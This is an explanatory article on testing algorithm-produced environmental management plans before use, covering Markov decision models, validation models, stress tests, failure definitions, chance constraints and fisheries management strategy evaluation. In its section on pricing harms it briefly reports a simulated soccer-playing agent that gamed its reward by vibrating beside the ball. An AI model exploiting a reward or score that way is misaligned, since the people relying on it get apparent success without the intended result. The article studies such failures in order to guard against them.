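# Testing environmental management plans before they are used: validation models, stress tests and small-scale trials

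## What a sequential plan is and why it needs checking

Environmental managers intervene repeatedly in a river, fishery, forest or wildlife population. They set catch quotas, release water from dams, send out patrols and clear invasive plants, and each season they start from the conditions the last one left. Algorithms can now plan the whole course of action. Such a plan, which computer scientists call a policy, is a rule for choosing an action at each step based on what the manager has observed so far. The simplest kind is a fixed schedule, such as releasing the same amount of water from a dam every year.

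An algorithm finds its plan using a planning model, a mathematical description of the river or population that leaves out most of the real system. A plan can look excellent in the model and fail in the field, and some failures, such as the loss of a species, are irreversible.

A decision problem is sequential when an action taken now changes what the manager can do or know later. Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, describe rangers who must decide when and where to patrol for poachers. The rangers find traps and camps only in the places they visit, so today's route limits what they know when they choose tomorrow's, and the poachers may move in response. Managers bringing a species back to an area must decide when, where and how many animals to release, and each release changes the population that the next one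 will join. An agency buying land for protection can buy a parcel now or wait for better information, but it can't spend the same money again when a better parcel comes up for sale.

### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical form for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has six parts:

- S, the set of states the system can be in
- A, the set of actions open to the manager
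- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ one step later
- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s, with costs counted as negative
- H, the number of steps, which may be infinite
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A plan π assigns an action π(s) to each state s, and the best plan has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ].

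In *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)*, Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021) model a local population of Sumatran tigers as either alive or extinct. Each year the managers either act against threats to the tigers or do nothing. The population's chance of dying out in a year is 10 percent without management and 5.8 percent with it, and an extinct population stays extinct. Because management costs money, a year of doing nothing while the tigers are alive is worth 175.1 in the model's units and a year of management 156.3, so a manager who looked only one year ahead would do nothing.

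The longer view reverses this. With γ at 0.95, the value V of a living population under constant management must satisfy V = 156.3 + 0.95 × 0.94184 × V, which gives about 1,485. Never managing gives about 1,208. The general rule behind this arithmetic is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

The best action has the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future value, assuming the manager also chooses the best action at each later step.

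The tiger example also shows how strongly the best plan depends on the numbers in T. If management actually cut the yearly risk of extinction to 9 percent instead of 5.8, constant management would be worth about 1,154, less than doing nothing, and the best plan would change. The manager could not detect the mistake from the model alone.

So far the managers know whether the tigers are alive. In practice they often don't, and the model for that situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set O of possible observations, a function Z(a, s′, o′) that gives the probability of observing o′ when action a has led to state s′, and a starting belief b₀, which is a probability for each state. After every step the manager revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

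b′(s′) = Z(a, s′, o′) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / p(o′ | b, a)

The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and it makes the new beliefs add up to 1. In the tiger model, managers who do not survey have a 1 percent chance a year of detecting a living population. A camera-trap survey raises that to 78 percent. If managers start out certain that the tigers are alive, manage for a year and see none, their belief that the tigers survive falls only to about 0.94, and almost all of that drop comes from the known risk of extinction. If they spend that year on a survey instead and still see none, it falls to about 0.66. The plan now has to map beliefs to actions, and Williams and Brown (2022) warn in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* that the mathematics becomes considerably more complex.

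The complexity carries over to the finished plan. Chadès and colleagues report that a flow chart of the tiger plan has 13 nodes, few enough to read and even simplify by hand. A similar problem is how to protect a population of Gouldian finches when four experts disagree about what helps the birds. The chart for that plan has 18,815 nodes, too many for any manager to judge the plan by reading it.

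### How algorithms produce plans

Dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation directly. The computation starts at the final step, where the value of every state is known, and works backwards one step at a time, using the values already computed to find the best action for each state (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). The method needs all of T, which pushes modellers toward small models. For example, the formal model for the Tallapoosa River, a species-rich river in the southeastern United States affected by a hydropower dam, had only three system states and four ways of releasing water (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, 2023).

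Reinforcement learning does not need an explicit T. The algorithm tries actions, collects rewards and gradually favors the actions that earned higher rewards. Its experience can come from a simulator, historical records or the real system, but for environmental problems, often only a simulator can provide enough. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulators for this purpose, includes a dam with default settings for Lake Como in northern Italy. The algorithm chooses how much water to release each day, and the simulator updates the water level every hour. The published settings switch evaporation off, so a plan trained with them does not account for water lost to the air. This may matter little at Como but could matter a good deal in a hot, dry basin.

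Both methods can prepare a plan for every situation beforehand. An online planner instead starts when a situation arises. It plans a short way ahead from the current state, carries out the first action and then plans again. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, built an online planner for the pumps of a city sewer system in eastern China. Every ten minutes, it simulated the next half hour and searched for the pump settings that would minimise flooding and sewer overflow.

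The researchers mainly studied a newer method, in which language models do the planning. One agent collects official rain warnings from the web. A second combines them with written operating experience and sets seven pumps at two stations. In simulations of ten real storms, the agents cut the volume of flooding and overflow by 69 to 91 percent compared with the existing rule, which switches pumps on when the water reaches a set level. The online planner cut it by 79 to 95 percent, but unlike any operator, it had complete data on the state of the network and could take more than 1,000 seconds per decision. It also planned with the same drainage model that the researchers used to score it.

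These are large gains, and the language models needed far fewer sensors to get them. But all ten storms came with official warnings, so the results do not cover storms that arrive without one. Rewording the prompts with synonyms also changed the results. For the steadiest of the four language models, the spread across wordings was 4.8 percent of the average. A tester would have to treat prompt wording as another variable, which is not necessary with a lookup table from dynamic programming.

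Arnold, Giuliani and Castelletti (2025), in *Can large language models replicate human decision-making in water system management?*, had a language model act as a reservoir operator, allocating water each month. Without specific training examples, it hedged, accepting small shortages early to lower the risk of large ones later. In some cases it did better than dynamic programming, particularly when conditions changed. A language model can also help produce a plan without choosing the actions itself. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (2026) describes a workflow in which field staff state their priorities and restrictions in ordinary language, a language model turns them into mathematical constraints, and a conventional solver computes the plan. For example, an instruction to stay away from a village becomes a limit of zero visits. The translation needs checking because the solver will optimise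 whatever it receives, including any mistakes.

### Why environmental plans are hard to test

The most obvious way to test a plan is to carry it out and observe the results. This works well for a website's recommendation system, because the operator can try a new version on some users, get results within days and withdraw the version if the results are bad. Environmental managers can rarely do any of these things.

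A plan's effects appear slowly. The United States Geological Survey ran its programme on the Tallapoosa for nearly a decade with yearly monitoring, which gives perhaps ten readings of how the river responds. Chapman and colleagues note that the best way to run the dam is still a central controversy there. There is also no second, identical river under the old release pattern to compare with, so a good year for fish may reflect the plan or the rain. Irreversibility makes this worse, because the outcome a manager most needs to learn about is the one the plan must avoid. In the tiger model, extinction is a state with no way out, so a trial that ended there would provide its information too late to use.

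A plan is also hard to judge when the population it manages is hard to detect. If managers have a 1 percent chance of seeing a living population in a year without a survey, a plan can fail long before anyone notices, or appear to fail while it is working. Conditions also change over time. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting quotas with a regularly updated set of population models since 1995, but the models leave out climate change, and Chapman and colleagues report that this has begun to limit their usefulness.

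People also respond to the plan. Records of past poaching, for example, show where poachers went under the old patrols. A new patrol plan gives them reason to go elsewhere, so a tester who replays the old records against the new plan will probably overrate it. Chapman and colleagues describe the more general problem of estimating how a plan would perform when no one in the historical data followed it.

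### What the conservation workshop recommended

Trying a plan directly is slow and dangerous, so most of the testing has to happen elsewhere first. The white paper by Xu and colleagues, which came out of an October 2022 workshop at Harvard University for computer scientists, ecologists and conservation organisations, covers validation in one short paragraph. Xu and colleagues argue that good plans often come from simple models and therefore need extensive checking. They recommend building additional validation models, which serve only to test the plan, stress-testing the plan to find its most likely failure modes, and trying it on a small scale before using it widely. Because no model covers every consequence of an action, they also recommend checking for unforeseen harm, for instance to marginalised groups or to parts of the environment that the plan was not about.

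The white paper's references for this advice come from outside conservation. For the general need to validate, it cites *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* by Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), which covers software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. For stress tests, it cites *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), whose main application is a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. For both validation models and small trials, it cites the report by Kochenderfer and colleagues on the same system. It gives no reference for its request for a check on unforeseen harm. Mykel Kochenderfer is an author of all three cited works, and Anthony Corso, first author of the survey, is also an author of the white paper.

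The evidence for this advice came from a much easier setting, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. The aircraft engineers could replay more than 100,000 recorded encounters and arrange a test flight, while a river manager has nothing comparable. The white paper partly acknowledges this difference. It lists transportation among the fields that a known model can represent accurately, again citing the aircraft report, and says that building accurate models is a key challenge in conservation. It is an open question whether the methods still work with a poor model and only one site, but their use in fisheries, water planning and conservation can help to answer it.

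### A reservoir small enough to test by hand

Reservoir operators constantly face sequential choices. At Folsom Dam in California, the Bureau of Reclamation has to decide whether to release the coldest water for salmon and steelhead in the autumn. The supply is limited, and using it may worsen conditions later in the season (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). A much simpler, imaginary reservoir is enough to show how each kind of test works.

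A reservoir holds at most 3 units of water and starts full. A normal year brings 3 units and a dry year brings none. The plan is to release 2 units every year, one to a town and one to a wetland. Any surplus above 3 units spills. The plan fails in the first year that storage plus inflow is below 2 units, because there is too little water to supply both.

Write sₜ for the storage at the start of year t and xₜ for the inflow, which is either 0 or 3. As long as the plan has not failed,

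sₜ₊₁ = min(3, sₜ + xₜ − 2)

This is the ordinary water balance for a reservoir. *Baseline hydropower generation offer curves* (2025) uses the same rule in its decision model, where the next level equals the old level plus inflow minus release, within the limits of the reservoir. *Markov-Based Modelling for Reservoir Management* (2026) uses a similar model to follow the yearly water balance of a real dam in the Spanish province of Jaén. The inflow is the disturbance, meaning the uncertain input that the plan does not control. One run of the model through a series of years is a rollout.

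If the first year is normal, the reservoir has 6 units, releases 2, spills 1 and is full again. This repeats for as long as the years are normal. If the first year is dry, the reservoir has only the 3 units it started with, releases 2 and keeps 1. If the second year is also dry, the reservoir has only 1 unit to release instead of the planned 2, and the plan fails.

It would be natural to conclude that the danger is two dry years in a row. The following rollout has no such pair:

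| Year | Inflow | Storage at start | Storage plus inflow | Left after releasing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dry) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (normal) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 (dry) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 (normal) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 (dry) | 0 | 1 | 1 | failure |

Each normal year restores only 1 unit after the release, while each dry year removes 2, so the reservoir runs down even if a normal year follows every dry one. A manager watching only for consecutive droughts would miss this decline.

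If each year is either wet or dry, there are 1,024 possible sequences over ten years and more than a billion over thirty. Corso and colleagues give this growth as one reason why failures that develop over time are hard to find. The systems they consider have many more than two possible disturbances at each step.

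## Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Two people who look at the same rollout should agree on whether the plan failed. Managers usually start with an aim that is too vague for this, such as keeping a fish stock healthy. Walter, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *When to conduct, and when not to conduct, management strategy evaluations*, distinguish such conceptual objectives from operational ones, which a model can measure. Managers need operational objectives before they see any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose ones that their favourite plan happens to meet.

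### From an aim to a test

Managers of the Colorado River want the humpback chub, an endangered fish, to survive in the Grand Canyon. Introduced rainbow trout eat young chub and compete with them. Crews can remove trout with electric current, making up to six trips a year at $75,000 each. Donovan, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Safety in Numbers*, looked for the cheapest removal plan that passes this test:

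P(Y₁ > 4,000 and Y₂ > 4,000 and … and Y₂₀ > 4,000) ≥ 0.90

Yₜ is the number of chub in the main river in year t, with younger fish converted to adult equivalents. The plan passes if Yₜ has at least a 90 percent chance of staying above 4,000 in all 20 years.

The managers' goal is 5,000 adults across the main river and a tributary. Donovan and colleagues assume the tributary always holds 2,000, so the main river needs 3,000, or 4,000 adult equivalents. If the tributary held fewer, a plan could pass the test but miss the goal. Other evaluations track far more than one population. *An Integrated Approach Is Needed for Ecosystem Based Fisheries Management* lists measures including discarded fish, the area of damaged habitat, the stability of the rules and the cost of patrols.

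The period matters because small yearly risks add up. If a population has a 5 percent chance of falling below its threshold each year, independently of other years, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 years is 64 percent. To keep the 20-year risk at 10 percent, the yearly risk must be about 0.5 percent. A fixed end date also allows a plan to let the population decline as the date approaches. Donovan and colleagues avoid this by reapplying the test each year to the next 20 years.

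For the threshold, fisheries scientists often use a limit reference point, a stock size that counts as unacceptable. It is separate from the target, which is the size they would like to see. The accepted probability of falling below the limit varies between organisations:

- The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises on fisheries in the Northeast Atlantic, allowed at most 5 percent in its advice on cod, saithe and whiting (ICES (2019)).
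- The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization translated "very low risk" for one cod stock into 10 percent or lower (NAFO).
- The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas requires less than 15 percent for bluefin, according to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE*.

The stocks and limits differ, so the strictest percentage does not necessarily give the most protection. Still, biology alone cannot explain why a 12 percent risk should be unacceptable for cod but acceptable for tuna. Donovan and colleagues openly list "Chosen" as the source of both the 4,000 and the 90 percent in their table of parameters.

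Such limits can overturn established practice. ICES's *Report of the Workshop for management strategy evaluation for Norway Pout (WKNPOUT)* describes a test in which the organisation's own standard method for advising on Norway pout catches failed the 5 percent limit. It probably failed because it set very high quotas after exceptionally good breeding years, when the stock estimates also contained errors.

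The last choice is whose losses to include. The chub test counts only chub, although many local Native American tribes consider the removal area sacred and some object to the removals. The model's cost of $75,000 per trip does not account for these objections.

### Pricing a harm or limiting its risk

The usual reward function in a Markov decision process combines everything into a single score, so every harm must be given a value on the same scale. A large enough gain elsewhere can then outweigh the loss of a species. Discounting also reduces the weight of late losses. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the tiger example, a loss in year 50 counts for less than 8 percent of the same loss today. Algorithms also maximize badly chosen scores in unintended ways. *Interactive visualization for testing Markov decision processes* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated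 soccer player that was rewarded for touching the ball, and so stood beside it and vibrated.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich encountered the pricing problem while working on tamarisk, an invasive plant that spreads along rivers in the American West. It crowds out native plants, uses up water and leaves salt in the soil. Computational Sustainability's *Approximately Optimal Planning for Invasive Species Management* explains that managers can remove tamarisk, replant native species or do both. Crowley's formulation in *Managing Invasive Species* minimises total cost within a yearly budget and has no separate limit on extinction.

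Dietterich, in *Reflections on Environmental Decision Making*, suggests adding a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome. For a plan π, with C(π) as its economic cost, the problem becomes:

minimise E[C(π)]
subject to P(extinction within 100 years | π) ≤ 0.01

The constraint removes the need to put a dollar value on the species, but someone still has to defend the 1 percent and the 100 years, and specify which species and which part of its range the constraint covers. Dietterich offers this as a potential solution and reports no tamarisk plan computed with it.

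The constraint still implies a price for failure. To solve the chub problem, Donovan and colleagues added a penalty for letting the population fall to 4,000, then looked for the smallest penalty that made the plan pass wherever passing was possible. That penalty was $380 million, equivalent to about $11 million a year forever, while the most intensive trout removal costs $450,000 a year. A manager who insists on the 90 percent test is therefore acting as if a collapse would cost $380 million. Donovan and colleagues suggest asking whether the true value of the chub is clearly above or below this figure, which is easier than estimating that value from scratch.

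A strict constraint may also be impossible to meet. In the earlier tiger model, the risk of extinction over a century is more than 99 percent even under constant management, so no plan can reduce it to 1 percent. ICES (2022) discusses fish stocks with more than a 5 percent risk of falling below their limit even without fishing. For invasive species, Yemshanov, Haight and colleagues (2017), in *A safety rule approach to surveillance and eradication of biological invasions*, set a desired probability of eradication and a minimum share of scenarios in which the programme must reach it. Allowing the programme to miss the target in the other scenarios makes the problem solvable, but someone must then decide which failures to tolerate.

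A limit on average harm is weaker than a chance constraint. Suppose a water plan may fall short by one unit per run on average. A plan that is short by one unit in every run satisfies the limit, and so does a plan that is short by ten units in one run out of ten. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, instead require that

P(Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dᵢ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

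for each kind of harm i. Here cᵢ is the harm done in one step, dᵢ is the most that a run may accumulate and δᵢ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. Each harm has its own limits, so a gain for one group can't cancel a loss for another.

These constraints are harder to compute because they depend on the whole run. A chub population could fall below 4,000 and then recover, so the model would need to record the fall when it happened. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent, so the state in year 100 shows whether it ever happened. Donovan and colleagues make the threshold work the same way by treating any population that reaches it as permanently collapsed.

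### How close a run came to failing

A pass-or-fail constraint limits how often a plan fails, but not how badly. If a plan is allowed to fail in 1 percent of runs, the optimisation gives no credit for preventing those failures or making them milder. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) warns that such plans can include deliberate breaches of safety limits in runs where this lowers costs.

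Testers can use a graded measure of how near a run came to failing, or how far past the limit it went. Stanford AI Lab describes two such measures. Miss distance is a physical gap, such as the closest approach between two aircraft. Robustness, in the sense used in temporal logic, measures how far a run is from breaking a formally stated rule about events over time.

For the reservoir, the margin in year t is sₜ + xₜ − 2, the water left over after supplying both the town and the wetland. In the five-year rollout in the previous section, the margins were 1, 2, 0, 1 and −1. A pass-or-fail test shows no problem until year five, although the plan had no water to spare in year three. The rule is that supply must always be sufficient, so the score for the whole run is its smallest margin, −1. If the wetland could survive one dry year but not two in a row, the tester would instead take the larger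 margin from each pair of consecutive years and use the smallest of those as the score.

Graded measures also help algorithms search for failures, because they show which disturbances bring a plan closer to failure. But adding a margin in fish to a margin in dollars would require an exchange rate, which would bring back the pricing problem, so it is safer to report the margins separately.

### Whose losses count

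Suppose dry and normal years alternate at the reservoir for ten years, starting with a dry one. When water is short, the manager releases whatever is left and serves the town first. The reservoir delivers 17 of the 20 planned units, or 85 percent. The town gets all ten of its units, while the wetland gets nothing in years five, seven and nine. Averages over time can be just as misleading, because a plan could leave the wetland dry for an entire decade and still supply it in 90 percent of the years in a century.

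Dietterich's slides contain a real policy question with the same difficulty: who should pay when a fire starts in one owner's forest and burns a neighbour's? The researchers simulated a rule that owners owe nothing if their land met a basic standard of fire safety. Total welfare was almost as high as when a single planner managed all the land. But the variance in the landowners' results rose from 1.89 to 3.84, because some owners had to bear the losses from fires that started on neighbouring land.

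Dietterich also suggests that people who disagree about values may find it easier to agree on a policy than on a reward function. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) provide some evidence in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*. They simulated 100 years of lightning fires in part of Oregon's Deschutes National Forest, where managers must either fight each fire or let it burn. They then used an algorithm to find a good plan for each of several reward functions, including ones that represented timber companies, politicians who do not pay for firefighting, and home owners who care about smoke and recreation.

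The timber and political plans both let most fires burn. The timber plan did so because this increased harvests, and the political plan because it moved the vegetation closer to an official restoration target. The timber and political groups could accept the same plan without agreeing on what a forest is for, which supports Dietterich's point.

The home owners' plan, however, suppressed about 80 percent of fires. An unweighted sum of all the costs and benefits produced a plan much like the timber and political ones, even though the sum included smoke. Three of the four reward functions therefore favoured letting fires burn, and the home owners would have had to live with the result. The timber companies and the politicians agreed on what to do, but they could still disagree about when to stop. If harvests fell while the vegetation kept improving, the timber companies would call the plan a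 failure and the politicians a success.

The groups were the researchers' approximations, so the study can't show what real groups would accept. In the full simulator, 50 runs per plan were also too few to identify the best plan for any group except the home owners.

Another option is to seek agreement on what to reject. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) applies this to an invasive crayfish in Sweden, ruling out responses that do badly across the whole range of plausible probabilities and values. People can accept that result without choosing a single set of weights, though several responses may remain.

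### How stakeholders set objectives in fisheries

Walter and colleagues argue that scientists should not define society's objectives for a fishery. In 2016, the council that manages fishing in New England's federal waters invited the public to help define objectives for Atlantic herring, which lobster fishers use as bait and which tuna, whales and seabirds eat. The council was preparing a management strategy evaluation, which tests complete decision rules in simulation. *Integrating management strategy evaluation into fisheries management* (Feeney, Boelke and colleagues, 2019) describes two open workshops, with 64 and 65 participants. The first led to 14 performance measures. Analysts then simulated 5,460 rules for setting catches, and participants in the second workshop discussed which results would be acceptable.

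Making the workshops open to anyone brought in people the organisers would not have thought to invite, including federal scientists with data on how seabirds depend on herring. It also slowed the work, because only about half of those at the second workshop had attended the first, and they ran out of time to narrow down the thousands of rules. Several people were mainly concerned about the removal of too many fish from a small area within days or weeks. They left the first workshop early when they realised it would not address this, because the models covered the whole stock on a timescale of years.

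Some participants treated the process as a negotiation and hid or exaggerated their preferences. Others misunderstood which event they were choosing an acceptable probability for. When an analyst asked how often a "fishery closure" would be acceptable, herring fishers said they could tolerate closures often. They were thinking of the familiar kind, when the fleet reaches its limit partway through the year, but the analyst meant a full year with no herring fishing. Their answer therefore didn't show how often they would accept a full-year closure.

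On feedback forms, participants gave their opportunity to contribute 4.1 out of 5 at the first workshop and 4.5 at the second. They gave the workshops only 3.3 and 3.2 for meeting their goals. Fewer than a third returned a form, and those who walked out early are probably missing from the scores.

*Closing the feedback loop* (Goethel, Lucey and colleagues, 2019) compares the herring process with two others. For Atlantic bluefin tuna, the modelling team chose performance measures and started testing before the dialogue with stakeholders began. For oysters in Maryland, a fixed group met nine times over two years and reached consensus recommendations. The oyster process looks better, but its task was also easier because it covered only one state's waters and had no set deadline, while the tuna commission had 52 member governments.

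Walter and colleagues warn that reopening clear objectives for consultation delays decisions and wears people out. They would save the full process for binding decisions, serious conflicts and cases where existing management has left out people or the ecosystem itself. Even a well-run workshop can set limits only on harms that its participants think of.

### Failure definitions for the reservoir

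The original definition treats the town and the wetland as a single water user, so a shortage for either counts as a failure. Here the definition covers ten years.

A second definition gives each its own test. The town fails in the first year it receives less than 1 unit, because people cannot go a year without water. The wetland fails in the third year it receives less than 1 unit, on the assumption that it can recover from two. With invented limits for the accepted risk, the plan must satisfy both of these:

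P(town fails within ten years) ≤ 0.01
P(wetland fails within ten years) ≤ 0.10

The definitions give different results for the same weather, again with the town served first:

| Ten-year run | Shared test | Town's test | Wetland's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and normal years alternate, dry first | fails in year 5 | passes | fails in year 9 |
| Two dry years, then eight normal | fails in year 2 | passes | passes |
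| Three dry years, then seven normal | fails in year 2 | fails in year 3 | passes |

All three runs fail the shared test, so its result is the same for a brief wetland shortage as for a year in which the town has no water. The separate tests distinguish these cases, but their results depend on which user gets water first. If the wetland had priority in the alternating run, it would receive its full unit every year, and the town would fail its test in year five.

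## Testing the plan in a second model

How often the reservoir plan fails depends on how often dry years occur and whether they cluster. Suppose local records show that one year in ten is dry. The simplest rainfall model gives each year a 0.1 probability of being dry, regardless of what happened in other years. Under this model, if the reservoir starts full, the plan fails the shared test within ten years in 8.4 percent of cases.

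Droughts often last longer than a year, so another modeller might make each year's weather depend on the year before. In this persistent model, the probability of a dry year is 0.4 after a dry year and 1/15 after a normal year. The long-run share of dry years, d, satisfies d = 0.4d + (1 − d)/15, which gives d = 0.1. Dry years are as common as before, but the plan now fails in 20.9 percent of cases if it starts after a normal year.

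| Plan has failed by the end of | Independent years | Persistent droughts |
|---|---|---|
| year 2 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| year 5 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| year 10 | 8.4% | 20.9% |

The figures for year 2 are the chance that both years are dry, which is 0.1 × 0.1 in the independent model and 1/15 × 0.4 in the persistent one. For later years, the modeller carries forward the probability of each storage level. There are only four levels, so the calculations are exact. In the persistent model, the modeller must also track whether the previous year was dry, which greatly affects the chance of failure. If the plan starts with a full reservoir just after a dry year, it fails in 31.4 percent of cases.

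A planner who used only the independent model would report 8.4 percent without making a single mistake in the arithmetic.

### Why a plan scores too well in its own model

The reservoir plan was not optimised, and optimisation makes the problem worse. A planning algorithm compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value plus some error from the model, so the chosen plan is likely to be one whose error happened to be large and favourable.

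Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the true value. The highest score will be about 25 percent too high on average. Adding more plans makes the overestimate larger. More runs of each plan do not help, because the errors come from the model, not from chance variation between runs.

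In a real model the errors are rarely independent. If a fishery model overstates how fast a population recovers, it gives every plan that involves heavy fishing too high a score, and the search will tend towards such plans. A better search algorithm then finds a plan that scores higher in the model but works less well in the real fishery.

Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, accept this limit for climate policy. They propose using several learning algorithms, each representing a region of the world, to search for policies inside a climate-economy model, and they concede that the result can only be as valid as the simulator. They are especially concerned about tipping points, where current simulators may be least accurate. They consider it fairly easy to check a learned policy against a conventional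 optimiser in the same simulator, but hard to check it against the world. They also suggest that it may be easier to recognise a disastrous course than to confirm a good one. The same is probably true of validation models, so failure in a plausible second model is a stronger reason to reconsider a plan than a pass is to trust it.

### Building the validation model

A validation model should differ from the planning model wherever a mistake could change the verdict on the plan. The difference may be structural, like the memory in the persistent rainfall model. In a fishery, a common structural question is whether the fish in an area belong to one breeding stock or several.

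The validation model can also be more detailed than the planning model, because it only has to run forward under one plan. It can use daily time steps, age classes or a map. For example, evaporation is switched off in the Lake Como simulator, which may be adequate for training a plan, but a tester could switch it on.

The second model is also a better test if it uses data that the planner did not, such as records from other years or instruments, and if a different team builds it. A team that builds both models will probably make the same assumptions twice. The second team should get the raw records, because the planner's cleaned version already reflects some of those assumptions.

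Each process added to a model brings parameters that the available records may not be enough to estimate. Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth (2007), in *Tips and tricks in designing management procedures*, advise fitting every test model to the available data and requiring a plan to cope only with alternatives that are consistent with those data. A model can fit history closely and still simulate a future that varies far too little. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, in *Management strategy evaluation*, advise also checking that the swings in the simulated future population, and the errors in the simulated stock estimates, are about as large as those of the past.

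Records don't always show which model is right. Suppose the reservoir's manager has 50 years of rainfall data with no two dry years in a row. This is only weak evidence against persistent droughts, because such a record has a 64 percent chance of occurring if years are independent and a 28 percent chance if droughts persist. A ratio of little more than two to one is not enough to justify discarding the persistent-drought model, in which the plan fails more than twice as often, so it is sensible to keep both.

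Two very different models can share a mistake. Both rainfall models assume the reservoir holds 3 units. If silt has reduced its capacity to 2, the chance of failure within ten years, starting full, is 13.4 percent with rainfall that is independent from year to year and 22.0 percent with persistent droughts. A new survey of the reservoir bed would reveal the silt, but comparing the two models would not.

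For example, ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting of the Bluefin Tuna Species* (2026) describes ten models of the eastern stock of Atlantic bluefin tuna, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to data on the ages of fish of a given length. The models estimate an unusual surge of young fish between 1990 and the early 2000s, when illegal fishing is known to have occurred. To account for the large catches, a model may have to include young fish that never existed, and the scientists doubted that the other data from those years could confirm the surge. Agreement between the ten models does not make the surge more credible, because they all use the same catch history. Partly because of the uncertain catches, ICCAT's scientists did not rely on the models to judge the stock's size against a benchmark.

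### Management strategy evaluation, step by step

Fisheries scientists have the most experience with this kind of testing. South African scientists used it to choose catch rules for anchovy in the 1980s, and the International Whaling Commission adopted it later that decade. Their method, called management strategy evaluation, tests the whole process, from choosing which data to collect and how to analyse them to applying the rule that turns the analysis into a catch limit.

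The scientists begin with an operating model, which plays the part of the real fish stock and fishery. It contains the true number of fish, but the rule under test never has access to that number. A simple version of one simulated year has four steps:

Survey: Iₜ = q Bₜ exp(εₜ)
Decision: Lₜ = h(I₁, …, Iₜ)
Catch: Cₜ = Lₜ exp(ηₜ)
Stock: Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ + g(Bₜ, wₜ) − Cₜ

Bₜ is the true biomass, or weight of fish in the sea, and Iₜ is the survey result, with average bias q and random error εₜ. The rule h sets a catch limit Lₜ from the surveys so far. The fleet then catches Cₜ, which differs from the limit by an error ηₜ. The function g gives the stock's natural growth, including the effects of chance events wₜ such as a good breeding year.

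Small errors can compound within a single year. Suppose the sea holds 100,000 tonnes of fish, the survey estimate is 20 percent too high, and the rule allows a catch of 10 percent of that estimate. The limit is then 12,000 tonnes. If the fleet exceeds it by 10 percent, it takes 13,200 tonnes, or 13.2 percent of the stock.

The next year's survey samples the smaller stock, so the rule will tend to lower the limit. According to Punt and colleagues, this feedback loop is what separates the method from a simple risk assessment, which projects the stock under a fixed catch. A projection without feedback exaggerates the risk because it leaves out managers' reactions to new data. The reservoir plan has no feedback, since it releases 2 units however low the water is.

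**The decision rule.** Some rules respond directly to the data. One for Namibian hake used the five-year trend in surveys and catch rates. Others first fit a population model to the data. According to Rademeyer and colleagues, these tend to give steadier catch limits, but the model does not need to be realistic. In tests for South African west coast hake, a crude model that ignored the ages of the fish outperformed a more realistic one, which tended to follow noise in the data. Rademeyer and colleagues suggest first trying each rule on error-free data and dropping any that fails.

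**The rule may be implemented imperfectly.** Fleets may exceed their limits, throw fish overboard or misreport their catch, and politicians may ignore the rule. Punt and colleagues report that in some evaluations this source of uncertainty outweighed all the others. The tests for Pacific sardine, a stock that crosses national borders, included a case in which only the United States followed the rule.

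One operating model is almost never enough, so scientists put the most plausible and influential alternatives into a central set, usually called the reference set, and use it to choose between rules. For South African hake, they created 24 models by combining two limits on natural mortality, three assumptions about which of two species the early catches contained, and four limits on how well the fish breed when the stock is small.

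A wider robustness set covers less likely problems, such as a biased survey, a drop in the number of fish the sea can support, or the loss of expected monitoring data. The hake team began with 28 such tests. To save time, they ran each with a constant catch and set aside those that gave results similar to the central set's. Rademeyer and colleagues still recommend running the chosen rule through the full robustness set before anyone adopts it.

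To combine results across models, each model has to be weighted by how likely it is. Formal statistics can rarely supply these plausibility weights, so some committees have each member propose weights independently and then debate them until they agree. The International Whaling Commission instead ranks each test as high, medium or low in plausibility. It discards the low ones and applies a less demanding safety standard to the medium ones than to the high ones.

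Whether the plan passes can depend on how the models are weighted. If the reservoir's manager accepts a 10 percent risk of shortage, the plan passes only if the persistent model has a weight below about 13 percent. After 50 years without consecutive dry years, a manager who had started with equal weights would still give that model a weight of about 30 percent, and the plan would fail. An average can also hide a terrible result in an unlikely model, so Rademeyer and colleagues want decision-makers to see such results separately.

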